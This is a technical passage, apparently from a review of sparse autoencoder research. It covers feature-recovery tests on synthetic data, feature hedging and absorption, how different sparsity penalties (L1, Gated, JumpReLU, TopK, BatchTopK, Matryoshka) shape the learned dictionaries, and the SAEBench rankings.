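Experimenters usually check recovery with cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. For each true feature, they find the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to the feature's direction, and count the feature as recovered if the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9. The average of these best similarities over all the true features is called the mean max cosine similarity.

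When a test uses activations constructed to fit the superposition account, an SAE's failure is more informative than its success, because the conditions favour the SAE. An SAE that succeeds could still fail on a language model whose activations have some other structure.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture ran the first study of this kind on SAEs in 2022, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They assigned random directions to twice as many features as there were dimensions, made some features more frequent than others, and correlated their occurrences. A plain SAE with an L1 penalty recovered the features almost completely, as long as the size of the penalty was within a range that spanned nearly a factor of ten. They had thought the SAE might well reconstruct the activations without finding the features, and with a smaller penalty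 this could happen. A dictionary up to eight times too large did almost as well as one of the right size. But this test had only two features per dimension, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by giving 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was present or absent independently of the others, and about 20 were present in each activation, usually with a strength close to 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the true values, which nobody could ensure for a real model.

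Korznikov and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE that enforce sparsity in different ways. TopK keeps the 20 largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest values in a whole batch of activations, so the number per activation can vary around 20. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold. Matryoshka also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself.

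In the first version of the experiment, every feature was present in 0.625% of activations. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three kinds recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet the three failing SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, which Korznikov and colleagues think most people would consider reasonably strong reconstruction.

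In the second version, the feature frequencies had a long tail, as they probably do in language. The most common features were present in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. All four kinds of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. They recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, as expected from the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues.

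These percentages can make the result look worse than it is, because a few features account for most of the activity. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. If each SAE found exactly the most common features, TopK would miss only about 1 occurrence in 70, while the others would miss almost half. The missed features would still be a problem for anyone who wants to find a particular rare one.

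TopK succeeded when the features had equal frequencies, so the activations contain enough information to identify the features. The other three SAEs must have learned a different dictionary that reconstructs the activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit allows fewer such alternatives. This is a little surprising, because TopK, unlike BatchTopK and JumpReLU, cannot adjust to the true number of active features, which varies between activations with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

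Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's lead would carry over to language models, because a TopK SAE trained on a real model did not perform noticeably better than partly random controls. That evidence is indirect, since nobody can count the recovered features in a real model.

### How crowded is a real model?

The ratio of 32 features per dimension comes from how people build SAEs, not from measurements of a model. Korznikov and colleagues used it for their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The same ratio makes directions overlap much more in a small space than in a large one. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a direction and its nearest neighbour have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.36. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, it is about 0.09.

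The interference is also larger. In 100 dimensions, 19 other active features of strength 1 typically shift a feature's reading by 0.44, compared with 0.09 in 2,304 dimensions. The experiment is therefore much more crowded than Gemma-2-2B would be with the same ratio and the same number of active features. The gap is smaller if Gemma-2-2B has more features active at once.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated and theirs are independent. Correlations may make the test harder, but a realistic number of dimensions would make it easier. The recovery rates of 7 to 9% are therefore not estimates for language models, where the rates could be higher or lower.

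In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger, less crowded test whose features depend on one another. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 present on average. Nearest neighbours have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to the overlap among a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The typical interference is about 0.21.

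About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. As in the hierarchies that Peng and colleagues studied, a child feature never occurs without its parent, and two children of the same parent never occur together. The features also have weak random correlations with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that nobody knows the right number of features, correlation strength or tree depth.

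The researchers trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they believe that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. To score an SAE, they paired each latent with the true feature closest to its direction and checked whether the two were active on the same inputs. The score, F1, is 1 for a perfect latent and combines precision (how often the feature is active when the latent is) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is).

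Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried five kinds of SAE, and Matryoshka did best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples, to detect the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, so one direction and one threshold per feature are almost enough to detect these features. The SAEs did not find equally good directions and thresholds, but the probes had the advantage of labels, which an SAE never gets.

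Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. This is a fair conclusion about artificial data, where the hypothesis holds by construction, but in a language model the SAE and the hypothesis could both be at fault.

The benchmark also shows that better reconstruction can come with worse latents. Of the five kinds of SAE, the matching pursuit SAE explained the most variance, but its latents matched the true features poorly. It picks its latents one at a time and subtracts the contribution of each before choosing the next, which is a stronger search than a one-layer encoder can do. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, it explained more variance but recovered the features less well. The stronger search apparently used the accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations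 with the wrong directions. Narrowing the amortisation gap is therefore not enough to improve the dictionary, and may make it worse.

Korznikov and colleagues ran four SAEs on the same data and got a different ranking. With a target L0 of 20, TopK came first with a mean max cosine similarity of 0.64, and Matryoshka came last with 0.31. With a target of 100, the scores were 0.83 and 0.38. Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka below BatchTopK and JumpReLU, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK, ranked it above both. The two groups used different scores and training recipes, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted the Matryoshka recipe so that fewer latents stopped firing. A ranking of SAE types may therefore depend as much on the training recipe as on the type.

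### Why SAEs mix features

Mixed latents can appear even when training works perfectly, because the true dictionary does not always have the lowest error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this with two perpendicular features, both of strength 1 when present. Feature 1 is present alone on 40% of inputs, both features are present on another 40%, and neither is on the remaining 20%. The SAE can use only one latent per input, too few when both features are present. The table shows the squared error for the paper's first two dictionaries and for two more on the same example. "Halfway" means the direction midway between the two features.

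| Latents | Error with feature 1 alone | Error with both features | Average error over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 and feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Halfway and feature 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Feature 1 and halfway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One latent, 32 degrees from feature 1 towards feature 2 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The true dictionary, in the first row, has the highest error. The third dictionary has no error, but it represents the combination of the two features and has no latent for feature 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training would move an SAE away from the true features even if it started with them.

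The last row of the table shows the effect of a dictionary that is too small. With only one latent, pointing it along feature 1 gives an average error of 0.40, and tilting it towards feature 2 reduces this to 0.15. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. An SAE with fewer latents than features adds a bit of a missing feature to the latents for features that tend to occur with it. Such a latent may fire on roughly the right inputs but point in the wrong direction.

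Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of L0 with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, and the first was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started another SAE at the true directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. This SAE added some of the first feature to each of the other four latents. When the correlation was negative, it subtracted some of the first feature instead, and when there was no correlation, it did not mix the features.

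Negative correlations are common in language because most topics are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Steering the model with this latent would also push it away from Harry Potter, which has nothing to do with French poetry.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. When the SAE had an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, also restricted to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

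When L0 is too high, reconstruction no longer favours the true directions. For example, once an SAE was allowed two latents at a time, it could reconstruct the features pointing north, south, east and west equally well from the diagonals.

A high L0 did less damage than a low one. With an L0 of 18 in the 50-feature test, many latents were still correct. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 during training learned the right features, whereas one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. In a version with only 25 latents for the 50 features, the mixing was smallest near an L0 of 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. Some mixing remained because the dictionary had too few latents.

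Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign that latents mix features. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions should be more similar. In SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average similarity between latents rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they mix features.

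The measure is rough, however. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B it was almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. If about 200 features are active at once in Gemma-2-2B, the typical interference there is about 0.29, between the 0.21 of SynthSAEBench and the 0.44 of the test with 3,200 features.

In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four SAEs failed even though L0 and dictionary size were set correctly and the features were uncorrelated. The best explanation so far is that training got stuck in a poor solution.

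### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Cosine similarity is usually measured between a feature and a latent's decoder direction, but whether the latent fires depends on its encoder direction and the sparsity rule. Suppose two latents have almost the same decoder direction, but the encoder always gives the second a larger value. If the sparsity rule keeps only the largest values, the first latent may never fire, even if its decoder direction matches the feature better.

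In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for such cases in a tiny version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with 32 features and 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent 95% of the time, and the model learned to represent only 22 of them. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations, a good one with an L0 of 4 and a deliberately poor one with an L0 of 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the nearest latent, gave the model an input with only that feature active, set the latent to zero, and measured the change in the model's output.

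In the poor SAE, removing 17 of the 22 latents (77%) had no effect because they had never fired. In the good SAE, this was true of 2 of the 22 (9%). Only one of the 17 had passed the recovery threshold of 0.90, with a similarity of 0.92, though Bal's abstract mistakenly says that all of them had. The other 16 were weak matches, so it is not very surprising that removing them had no effect.

Bal then retrained both SAEs with stricter control over rounding differences. The whole second run takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor. The good SAE again recovered all 22 features, 2 of which had latents that never fired. The poor SAE recovered 18 features, 3 of which (17%) had latents that never fired. In the earlier runs, an SAE with the same settings as the poor one had recovered only about a tenth of the 22, so rates from such a small experiment are unstable.

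All five silent latents in the second run come from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. For example, features 1 and 8 lie on the same line, and the good SAE has one latent along it. The latent's cosine similarity is almost 1 with feature 1 and almost −1 with feature 8. Bal ignores the sign, as many researchers do, so the latent counts as a match for both. But the encoder passes only positive values, so the latent fires for feature 1 and never for feature 8.

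Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign when they measure recovery, so their rule would count feature 8 as missed. The second run is therefore better evidence about the scoring rule than about hidden failures in well-matched latents. The latents still had some use. When Bal forced the latent for features 1 and 8 to a negative value, which it never takes on its own, feature 8 rose in the model's output with little effect on the other features.

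Bal also tried the test on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of these latents never fired when its concept was present. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but anyone with examples of a concept can easily check whether the matching latent fires on them.

### A language model with known neurons

Artificial activations lack whatever structure language gives real ones. To address this, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a sparse five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but for each token the model keeps only the eight largest neuron values and sets the rest to zero. The block's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known 256-dimensional vectors, which is the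 structure an SAE assumes.

People can also describe most of these neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina tested this with GPT-4o-mini, much as Cunningham and colleagues had tested latents with GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted whether a neuron was active 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. A transcoder is a variant of the SAE that predicts the output of an MLP block from its input, so it has to imitate the block's calculation, while the SAE receives only the output. The transcoder came closer to the neurons' output vectors, with a mean max cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465 for the SAE. Its reconstruction error was also about a quarter of the SAE's.

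Neither method came close to full recovery. The transcoder's cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and the SAE's 0.465 to 62 degrees. A dictionary of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.23, so the SAE learned something about the neurons, but not much given that it had the correct size, the correct L0 and data that fit its assumptions exactly. Results were similar at other sparsity settings, with SAEs scoring between 0.37 and 0.47 and transcoders between 0.56 and 0.72.

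The transcoder may do better because it receives the input that determines which neurons fire, while the SAE has to infer which ones fired from the sum of their outputs. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina think an SAE can reconstruct the output with convenient directions that play no part in the calculation, and that a transcoder is less able to do this. The transcoder also has the same basic form as the sparse block (a matrix, a rule that keeps a few large values, and another matrix). It still did better when its sparsity rule differed from the model's, but the rest of the form stayed the same. An ordinary MLP block has no sparsity rule, so the transcoder's advantage there could be smaller.

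The neurons may also not be strictly the right answer. The model does compute them, but later layers may read combinations of them. If two neurons almost always fire together, a single latent for the pair could describe the model just as well. The score of 0.465 therefore shows that the SAE did not find the neurons, but some of its latents could still be useful units of another kind.

The same model offers some evidence about where polysemantic neurons come from. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an ordinary MLP block to imitate the sparse one using 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse block has. About 150 sparse neurons were needed to account for 80% of what a typical neuron in the smaller block responded to. One neuron in the smaller block mixed sparse neurons that fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and have unrelated effects on the next word. Compressing a known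 set of sparse neurons into fewer neurons, in a model trained on real text, produced the kind of mixture that superposition predicts. But the smaller block had a sparse block to imitate, which an ordinary language model does not have during training.

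## Changing the sparsity penalty

The four kinds of SAE in the test with 3,200 artificial features differed mainly in how they enforced sparsity. This choice also affects which latents fire, and so what each latent learns, when SAEs are trained on a language model. Each method also relies on an assumption about features, such as how many are active on a token or how strong a feature must be to count as present.

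### Six methods

Before the ReLU, an SAE's encoder computes one number for each latent, called the pre-activation. The methods differ in how they turn the list of pre-activations, a, into latent values, z, and in what they add to the reconstruction error.

The first SAEs on language models set z = ReLU(a) and added the L1 penalty, λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D), to the loss. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, low. But L0 changes only in whole steps, so gradient descent, which trains a network by following the slope of the loss, can't minimize it directly. Leask and colleagues describe L1 as an approximation to L0.

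The approximation penalises the strength of features as well as their number. One feature of strength 3 incurs the same penalty as three features of strength 1, so an SAE can lower its loss by underestimating the strength of every feature. Suppose the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation contains an amount a of one of them. The SAE then minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the strength it reports, and the best value of z is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. This operation, called soft-thresholding, subtracts λ/2 from every active latent. Bal points out that this effect, known as shrinkage, makes the reported strengths systematically too low.

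Shrinkage is probably one reason L1 SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than other kinds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. The L1 SAE explained 83.3% of the variance with an L0 of 62, compared with 89.2% for TopK at 64 and 88.4% for JumpReLU at 58. But reducing shrinkage does not guarantee better latents. Researchers at Anthropic replaced L1 with a tanh penalty, which levels off as a latent's value grows and so shrinks strong features less. They reported in an update on the company's Transformer Circuits site that this improved the trade-off between L0 and error but made the latents significantly less interpretable.

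Gated SAEs avoid shrinkage by deciding whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. A second set of pre-activations, g = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate, acts as a set of gates:

z_i = ReLU(a_i) if g_i > 0, and z_i = 0 otherwise.

The L1 penalty applies to the positive gate values and not to z, so a latent can keep its full strength. A gate that is either open or closed provides no gradient for training, so an extra loss term trains the gates by reconstructing the activation from their positive values alone. In the standard design, each latent's strength uses a rescaled copy of its gate's weights, so each latent switches on at a fixed level of its own pre-activation.

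JumpReLU SAEs set this level directly, with a learned threshold θ_i for each latent:

z_i = a_i if a_i > θ_i, and z_i = 0 otherwise.

The penalty is λ times the number of active latents (L0), and training uses an approximate gradient to adjust the thresholds. This method assumes that one threshold per feature can separate real occurrences from interference. Experimenters cannot set L0 directly, so they have to search for a λ that gives the L0 they want. According to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the original evaluation of JumpReLU therefore compared SAEs with significantly different L0s.

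TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty because they keep only the k largest pre-activations on each token, which fixes L0 directly. A fixed k is suitable only if every token, whether a comma or a rare technical term, has about the same number of active features. A latent that stops appearing in the top k receives no gradient, so it may never fire again. Gerasimov and colleagues counter this with an extra loss term that trains any latent silent for more than 20 batches to reconstruct what the active latents miss.

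BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest latent activations in a batch of B tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens but averages k. During training, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. This dependence would be awkward in use, so a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule after training, as *an introduction to saes and their variants for mech interp* explains.

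Matryoshka SAEs, in the version described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), select latents as BatchTopK does but change the reconstruction error. They arrange the dictionary in nested groups, which contain the first m₁ latents, the first m₂, and so on up to all D. If x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, the loss is

‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(D)‖².

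The earliest latents have to reconstruct activations without the later ones, which favours general features, and the later latents can add detail. This method assumes that features come in levels of generality, and the experimenter has to choose the group sizes.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce feature absorption. An SAE might have one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". It can then use one fewer latent on "snake" by including "starts with S" in the direction of the "snake" latent, and the general latent no longer fires on that word. Dropping L1 does not prevent this. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 perpendicular artificial features. It occurs there because using fewer latents on one token leaves more for others. In a Matryoshka SAE, a general latent that failed to fire on "snake" would increase the error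 of the smaller groups of latents, which do not include the "snake" latent.

### Two tokens and four latents

A hypothetical SAE has four perpendicular decoder directions of length 1. Its pre-activations are (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2) on token 1 and (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1) on token 2, and these are also the exact amounts of each direction in the two activations. The table shows what five of the methods do with these pre-activations.

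| Method | Values on token 1 | Values on token 2 | Total squared error | Pull on latent 1 towards direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, subtracting 0.5 | (2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0) | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| Gated, gates opening at 0.5 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0) | 0.05 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.35 | 3.33 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.0 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2.80 | 2.70 |
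| BatchTopK, average of 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 1.18 | 0.63 |

The first two rows have the same active latents, so shrinkage accounts for almost all of the difference in their errors. Subtracting 0.5 removes a sixth of the strongest value but more than half of a value of 0.9, so it also distorts relative strengths. On token 1, latent 1 is really 3.3 times as strong as latent 3, but in the L1 SAE it is 6.25 times as strong.

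The number of active values over the two tokens ranges from two to six depending on the method, so ranking the methods by error would be unfair. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 would give the same values as the Gated SAE.

Token 2, which has three pre-activations of similar, moderate size, shows how the assumptions differ. TopK keeps two and drops the third, which is only slightly weaker. BatchTopK keeps one, because token 1 has taken three of the four places, and JumpReLU keeps none. JumpReLU therefore misses all three if they are real features, but it is the only method in the table that is right if they are all interference. The pre-activations alone do not show which is the case.

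These choices also affect what the SAE learns. For each token, training moves a latent's decoder direction in proportion to z_i(x − x̂), the latent's value times the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so a latent with value zero does not move. The last column of the table shows the total pull on latent 1 towards latent 3's direction over the two tokens. Under TopK, latent 3 never fires, so its direction is missing from both reconstructions and latent 1 moves towards it. Under BatchTopK, latent 3 fires on token 1, which removes most of that pull.

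A Matryoshka SAE whose first group contained latents 1 and 2 would add 3.33 to BatchTopK's 0.63, because that group has to reconstruct both tokens without latent 3. The first group acts as a small SAE inside a larger one, so it should be prone to the feature hedging that Chanin and colleagues found in SAEs with too few latents.

Many of these pulls cancel out over billions of tokens, but not when two features regularly occur together. In that case, SAEs that start with identical weights can learn different dictionaries because they kept different latents active.

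### Which concepts each encoder can isolate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every kind of SAE suits one geometric arrangement of concepts and misses concepts arranged differently. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent, for example, fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept's activations from all others.

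A TopK latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the region of activation space where it fires depends on the whole dictionary. Hindupur and colleagues describe this region as a union of high-dimensional pyramids, which suits concepts that differ in angle. By their account, TopK allows more flexible boundaries than ReLU and JumpReLU, which need flat ones. But unlike them, it cannot adapt to concepts of different dimension, because fixing k assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions.

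The first test used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. Some clusters lay far enough from the origin for a flat boundary to separate them from the others, while the rest lay too close in. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that could be separated this way, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that couldn't. TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster, so its more flexible regions helped less than the theory had suggested.

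The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, this happened at k = 8. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and stayed above 80% for nearly all of them.

Hindupur and colleagues then trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and checked whether individual latents matched parts of speech. TopK again needed different values of k for different parts of speech, and ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores. For images, they used the vision model DINOv2 and ten classes of photograph, with only 200 latents per SAE.

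In each setting they also tried SpaDE, an SAE they designed to avoid both problems. Its latents respond to distance from a learned point instead of position along a direction, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE scored a perfect F1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane, on the parts of speech and on a few image classes, including French horns and gas pumps.

These tests show convincingly that the encoder limits which groups of activations a single latent can isolate, but they are weaker evidence about the features of a language model. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mutually exclusive concepts, whereas the superposition account assumes that several features are present at once and add up. A latent that fires for exactly one cluster could, like the "blue square" latent, stand for a combination of simpler features. In the image test, the target classes came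 from people's labels, and the experiment did not test whether DINOv2 represents "gas pump" as a unit. SpaDE has its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and in the plane it split one cluster into smaller ones.

Hindupur and colleagues did not test BatchTopK, which should handle concepts of different dimensions better than TopK does. But once a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, each BatchTopK latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, as a JumpReLU latent does.

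### Do different penalties find the same latents?

If the penalty hardly mattered, SAEs trained on the same activations with different penalties would learn mostly the same directions. One could check this by matching each latent in one dictionary to its nearest counterpart in another, counting the matches above a similarity threshold, and examining what the unmatched latents respond to. Very few published studies do this. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, included several kinds of SAE, but they matched SAEs of the same kind trained from different random seeds. They found that L1 SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

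An appendix to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on the same activations. From each SAE, they took the latents whose average activation had increased most during the language model's reinforcement learning, and compared their decoder directions with those from the other SAEs. Among TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the best matches had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. Between ReLU and JumpReLU, the similarity was 0.81. Between these two groups of SAEs, it was close to that of random directions.

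A similarity of 0.30 is far below 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose use for calling two latents the same. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The TopK SAE had an L0 of 32, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more than 5,000 active latents, so those two were not sparse in any useful sense. Du and colleagues attribute the near-random matches to this difference in sparsity.

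They also seem to have searched for matches among only a few dozen latents per SAE, so a latent's true counterpart could have been outside the set. In the 1,536 dimensions of their main model, a random direction would have a best match of about 0.10 in a full dictionary of 12,288 latents, but their baseline is 0.05. They don't compare two SAEs with the same penalty and different seeds, which would show how much of the disagreement would have occurred anyway. They also don't report what share of latents matched or what the unmatched ones respond to.

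Less direct evidence shows that the penalty changes the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies a layer of GPT-2 in which 97% of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct a signal of size 10 along this direction with one aligned latent at value 10, or with two latents at value 10 that lie 60 degrees from the direction on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel. TopK penalizes neither solution as long as the second latent fits within its limit, but the L1 penalty is 10 for the first and 20 for the second.

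Delisle and Tan therefore added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE and kept the other settings the same. L0 barely changed, from 64.00 to 63.47, and the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction went from 13.94% to 13.87%. But the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction (with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.55) rose from 65 to 1,307, out of 3,072. Two SAEs with nearly the same L0 and error can therefore have dictionaries with clearly different geometry. A latent needs to tilt only slightly to enter this group, so we can't tell from the count how many latents lost their match. The increase is also a little surprising, because on the simple argument the penalty should favour one fully aligned latent over many partly aligned ones.

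Other studies compare overall properties of dictionaries. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, reports that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, although the average latent is about equally interpretable in all three. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. At low L0 the two behaved alike. At high L0, JumpReLU latents were better at detecting labelled concepts. The average similarity between them also rose much less, and high similarity can be a sign of mixed features. They suspect that JumpReLU latents can stay near the right threshold even when the overall L0 is too high.

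Comparisons between published dictionaries are harder to interpret because the dictionaries often differ in more than the penalty. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measured the damage from removing latents in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. With dictionaries of equal size, removing JumpReLU latents did slightly more damage than removing TopK latents. But two JumpReLU SAEs with different training recipes differed widely. On a logarithmic scale, the median damage was 2.06 for the first and 0.51 for the second. One likely reason is that only the second had decoder directions of length 1.

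SAEs can also combine a sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on active latents. Jacquier and Vakalopoulou (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, added penalties to TopK SAEs on vision models and concluded that the two complement each other. One of their penalties concentrated information in fewer latents and made reconstruction less sensitive to changes in k after training.

### Rankings on SAEBench

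In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared the six kinds of dictionary described above and P-annealing, a variant of L1 whose penalty changes shape during training. They trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0s from 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight tests. The table gives results on seven of these tests for the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka's lead in the table is for L0s of about 40 to 200 unless otherwise noted.

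| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation | BatchTopK first and ReLU last at L0 below 100 |
| Absorption | Whether general latents fail to fire where specific ones do | Matryoshka first, ReLU last |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can detect a labelled concept | Matryoshka first, but ReLU has the best score overall at L0 above 200 |
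| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | Matryoshka first, ReLU last |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | Matryoshka first, ReLU last |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can place Paris in Japan while its language stays French | Matryoshka first, ReLU last |
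| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects | ReLU comparable to the others |

In the eighth test, a language model describes latents and predicts when they fire, and SAEs with a low L0 often did better.

Matryoshka did best on five of the eight tests but came fifth of seven in loss recovered at low L0, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, and ahead of P-annealing and ReLU. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would therefore have missed the one that did best on most of the other tests. Gated recovered more of the loss than P-annealing but had more absorption.

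The ranking also depends on L0. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences in loss recovered disappeared, and only P-annealing and ReLU were still behind. Above 200, Matryoshka often lost its lead on the tests where it had been ahead. The best L0 also varied by test. Scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were highest above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200.

Absorption got worse for every kind of SAE as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Spurious correlation removal generally improved with size for Matryoshka SAEs and got worse for most of the others. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting breaks up general concepts in the other large dictionaries, while Matryoshka's nested groups preserve them.

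None of the eight tests compares latents with the model's own features, because nobody has a list of them. Most of the tests use concepts that people chose in advance, such as first letters, professions and countries. Karvonen and colleagues warn that these concepts are a small part of what a language model represents, and that any single overall score would depend on arbitrary weights. Matryoshka's results are good evidence that it keeps such concepts in separate latents, which is useful for finding or removing them, but they do not show that the model divides its activations in the same way. Matryoshka did worse than TopK on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where the true features were known.

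Even with labelled concepts, the ranking can change between models. Matryoshka led in spurious correlation removal on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M, which is less than a tenth the size. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work properly.

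## Retraining with new seeds, sizes and data

An SAE's dictionary can change even when the sparsity penalty stays the same. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and the experimenters choose the dictionary size and the training text. None of these choices affects the language model, so if an SAE finds features that belong to the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them too.

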